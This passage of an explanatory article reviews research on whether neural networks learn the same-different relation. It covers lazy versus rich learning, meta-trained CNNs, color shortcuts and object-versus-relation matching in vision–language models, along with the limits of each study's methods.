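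$$\frac{|z_1 + z_2|^2}{d} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|z_1|^2 + |z_2|^2}{d}.$$

The two averages are about equal if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are unrelated, but the first is twice the second if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are identical. Total ink varies more among "same" images for the same reason. The lazy network can add up many small differences of this kind by giving positive weights to "same" training pairs and negative weights to "different" ones.

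Each training pair contributes a difference of only about $1/d$, mixed with much larger chance overlaps. The network therefore needs many symbols, and more as the dimension grows. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error falls at least as fast as $\exp(-L/d^2)$, up to constants, so in the worst case doubling the dimension requires four times as many symbols. Their simulations were consistent with this growth, and the lazy network often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols while the rich one needed only a few.

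(The proof suggests weights of 1 for "same" pairs and −1.1 for "different" ones. By the study's own expansion of $K$, these would make the network call most new "same" pairs "different" once $d$ is above about seven. Weights whose sizes differ by a fraction of order $1/d$ avoid the problem and lead to the same bound.)

The gap between the two averages is $2\,z_1 \cdot z_2 / d$, which is proportional to the dot product of the new symbols. At this level of approximation, the lazy network therefore also measures how similar the two symbols are, but its measurement is much noisier for the same data.

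### Noise and images

Tong and Pehlevan also added random noise to every symbol, so that even "same" pairs no longer matched exactly. They compared the networks with two ideal observers. The first is based on the assumption that every input is a noisy copy of a training symbol, and the second uses the actual process that generates new symbols. With enough training symbols, the rich network approached the second observer's accuracy at every noise level tested. Lazier networks tended to level off at a lower accuracy, although with more noise they were still more accurate than the first observer.

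The noise result is good evidence against memorization, but it is also compatible with a similarity cutoff, because the second observer's decision depends only on the dot product of the two inputs, their lengths and the amount of noise. Answering correctly in this version of the task requires allowing for some difference between the inputs.

The same kind of network then judged images from three sources.

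| Images | What counts as "same" | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSVRT, 25 × 25 pixels by default | Identical 5 × 5 patterns | Patterns | Richer networks needed far fewer training patterns, and a rich one stayed perfect as images grew |
| Pentominoes (shapes made of five squares), 14 × 14 pixels by default | Same shape after rotation | Some of the 18 shapes | Richer networks needed fewer shapes, but accuracy fell somewhat in larger images |
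| CIFAR-100, pairs of photographs | Same category, such as two lions | Categories | Richer networks usually did better, but the richest did worst |

The PSVRT patterns could appear only in the cells of a grid, so the result does not necessarily contradict the 2018 experiments, in which larger images made learning harder. A 25-pixel image has 25 cells and therefore 300 pairs of places, whereas the 2018 items could lie almost anywhere. The test also used new patterns but no new layouts. A rich network could have learned a comparison for every pair of places, so the result does not settle whether networks store layouts.

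For the photographs, the network received features from VGG-19, a CNN pretrained on ImageNet. The held-out categories were new to the small network, but ImageNet includes lions, tigers and many other things in CIFAR-100. Much of the network's performance on those categories may therefore come from the pretrained features. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that the richest network overfitted the limited number of training photographs.

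All the image scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers trained each network for a fixed period and reported its best test accuracy at any point during training. This raises scores more for networks whose accuracy fluctuates than for stable ones. The effect is unlikely to explain the large gaps in the simpler tasks, but it makes small differences hard to interpret.

*Feature Learning Beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, a 2025 conference paper, argues that the rich and lazy categories do not fully describe how networks learn, because features can change in various ways depending on the algorithm, the architecture and the data. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) found that networks whose features change more also forget more when the training data shift. A rich network fine-tuned on squiggles might, for example, lose some of the features it learned in pretraining.

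It is also unclear how far the theory explains the shortcuts in larger vision networks. The studies of those networks did not measure richness, and $\gamma = 1$ corresponds to a common way of setting up networks. If the larger networks were already learning richly, lazy learning cannot explain why they compared colors.

### Practicing on small sets of images

The second study changed the training algorithm more drastically. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, by Max Gupta, Sunayana Rane and colleagues, used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well from a few examples.

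The training data came in "episodes". Each episode used a single drawing style and had two parts, a support set of 4 to 10 labeled images for practice and a query set of 3 images for evaluation. In every episode, the algorithm

1. copies the network's current weights $\theta$
2. adjusts the copy to fit the support set, giving $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta)$, where $L_S$ is the error on the support set and $\alpha$ is the size of the step
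3. measures the copy's error on the query set, $L_Q(\theta')$
4. changes the original weights $\theta$ so that, after the same practice, the error on the query set would be lower.

Ordinary training reduces the error on the images the network has just processed. Here, the weights improve only if practice on some images helps with others. For a small step the query error is approximately

$$L_Q(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla L_Q(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_S(\theta).$$

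The second term lowers the error when the same change would help on both the support images and the query images. Memorizing particular curves would not help on both.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the pressure also favors abstract features over low-level ones. That is less certain, because the support and query images in an episode share a drawing style. In an episode of arrow drawings, a trick that works only for arrows would help with both. A single set of starting weights has to serve all the styles, which discourages such tricks, but ordinary training on a mixture of styles has the same requirement.

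### Ordinary and meta-trained CNNs

The experiment used CNNs with two, four or six convolutional layers, modeled on the designs from 2018. The ten image sets were the original SVRT problem 1 and the nine styles that Puebla and Bowers made in 2022. Each set had 1,000 episodes, or about 10,000 images, for a total of about 100,000 images. The ordinary networks trained on the same images, with the episodes merged into one set.

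| Image set | Ordinary training on all ten sets | Meta-training on all ten sets, six layers | Meta-training without this set, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, regular, irregular, open, wider line, random color, filled | Near 50% | Nearly 100% | About 95% on each |
| Arrows | Near 50% | Nearly 100% | Lower |
| Scrambled | 99% with two layers | Nearly 100% | Lower |
| Lines | 80% with two layers | Nearly 100% | Lowest, but consistently above 50% |

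The first two columns of results are for new images in styles the network had trained on. The last column is for a harder test, in which one style was left out of training, as in the leave-one-out simulations with ResNets. Depth mattered a great deal. The two-layer meta-trained network stayed at chance on most sets even when its training included them.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that CNNs cannot learn the relation. Small networks without pretraining learned to judge ten kinds of drawing, and their accuracy on seven held-out styles is much too high to be luck. But the comparison between training methods is less clear-cut than it first appears.

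100,000 images may be too few for ordinary training. Messina and colleagues' ResNet-18 needed about 200,000 images of a single SVRT problem to reach 90%. Ordinary training also used a learning rate of 0.001, while meta-training used 0.01 for practice and 0.0001 for the lasting changes, so some of the gap may come from tuning. The result shows that networks learn more from these images with meta-training, but it doesn't show that ordinary training could never succeed.

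The last column is also harder to interpret because the network adjusted its weights to a few labeled images in each held-out style before judging that style. Puebla and Bowers' ResNets received no such examples. A few labeled images could correct a badly placed cutoff for the new drawings, and a misplaced cutoff explains some of the failures on unfamiliar objects in other studies. It can't explain all the ResNets' failures, since many of them also had a low AUC, but correcting the cutoff could make a rule that depends on resemblance look more general than it is.

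The pattern of scores fits that possibility. The seven easier styles are mostly curves or polygons in which the two shapes of a "different" pair are unrelated, and when one of these styles is left out, the training data still includes similar styles. In the three harder styles, the two shapes of a "different" pair have much in common. The experiment did not include the rectangles or straight lines on which the squiggle-trained vision transformer failed.

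Gupta and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal states, so they base their conclusion that the networks have "internalized" an abstract version of the relation only on accuracy. A relational representation would explain that accuracy, but a good measure of resemblance would also explain it if training on the practice images can adjust the cutoff for judging two images the same.

### Two exceptions

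The ordinary two-layer network's scores on scrambled shapes and lines may be the clearest sign of a shortcut in the experiment. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the network gets these scores because the sets contain only straight lines and right angles, which a shallow network detects easily. The network may instead be detecting loose pieces in the scrambled set, where a "different" image shows a polygon next to its own displaced pieces. That would be enough if "same" images always show intact polygons. For the lines, the network would only need detectors for the two mirror-image forms.

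Neither rule compares two shapes, and neither works on the other drawing styles. This would explain why a network that scored 99% on scrambled shapes was still near chance on polygons. It might also partly explain why these sets are hard when they are left out of training, because the network doesn't learn the rule and has to make a fine comparison instead.

On the other eight sets, the ordinary networks were near chance on new images in the same styles, which means they had not learned even a shortcut. So for most drawing styles, the experiment explains why a network fails to learn anything general, not why it learns one successful rule rather than another.

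### Architecture, data or training procedure?

The most informative comparisons change one factor and hold the others fixed.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Richness of learning | Network with one hidden layer, kind of training data | A handful of training symbols was enough, instead of hundreds or thousands |
| Training algorithm | CNN with six layers, training images | Accuracy on new images rose from near 50% to nearly 100% |
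| Number of convolutional layers | Meta-training, training images | Accuracy rose from near 50% on most sets with two layers to nearly 100% with six |
| Color and texture in the training images | CLIP-pretrained ViT, 16 outlines | Accuracy on handwritten characters rose from 56.0% to 93.3% |

The idea that the architecture cannot express the relation now looks like the weakest of the three. A network with four hidden units can express a rough version of equality, and the same six-layer design can fail or succeed depending on how it learns. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* had already reported that simple networks learn basic equality from relatively little data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes later success, using standard training, on the harder task of comparing two pairs when each object is a pattern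 spread over many numbers. Many researchers had concluded from the early failures that the architecture was the problem, and Tartaglini and colleagues list special designs that others built to encourage relational reasoning.

In these simpler tasks, though, the two objects arrive in separate, fixed positions, whereas a network that judges images has to find the objects first. Kellman and colleagues still present it as an open problem that CNNs trained to classify images seem to lack access to abstract relations. The effect of depth in the meta-learning experiment and the advantage of Siamese networks, which receive the objects already separated, also suggest that architecture affects which rules a network can learn easily. Architecture is therefore still part of the explanation, although it doesn't limit which rules a network can learn at all.

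The training data are the best explanation for the color shortcut. Changing only the color and texture of the training images, as in the last row of the table, is enough to make the same network compare outlines on a new kind of object. The noise squares also support this explanation, since they apparently taught a network to compare a small patch. More varied data may not prevent a shortcut if the same cue works on all of it.

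The effect of the training procedure is clearest in the first two rows, where the data allow a general comparison but only some networks learn it. The procedure could also determine which cue a network learns when several fit the training data equally well, but neither study tests this directly. A direct test would train a rich and a lazy network, or an ordinary and a meta-trained one, on images in which color and shape both give the answer, and then test them on images that separate the two cues.

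Richer learning may not favor shape in such a test. Tied weights let a network compare two objects, but the network learns those weights from whatever distinguishes its training pairs. If color distinguishes them well, a rich network should quickly learn to compare color. Meta-training has the same weakness when support and query images share the cue, because learning to compare colors in one set would help with the other.

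Model size may matter too, though it is hard to separate from the other causes. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tested whether vision–language models match images by their objects or by a relation. In one version, the two sample images shared only the number of objects, for example three red squares and three blue triangles. The relational match was three green circles, and the competing choice was five red squares, which had the same objects as the first sample but the wrong number. In three model families, the share of relational choices was 46, 30 and 73 percentage points higher in larger models than in smaller ones.

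So larger models in these families choose the superficial match less often, at least when the relation is a shared number. Increasing model size does not remove the problem entirely, since three frontier models that reached the top score on patterns of color and size did not reach it on number. Models of different sizes may also differ in their training, so we can't tell from the trend which of the three causes is responsible.
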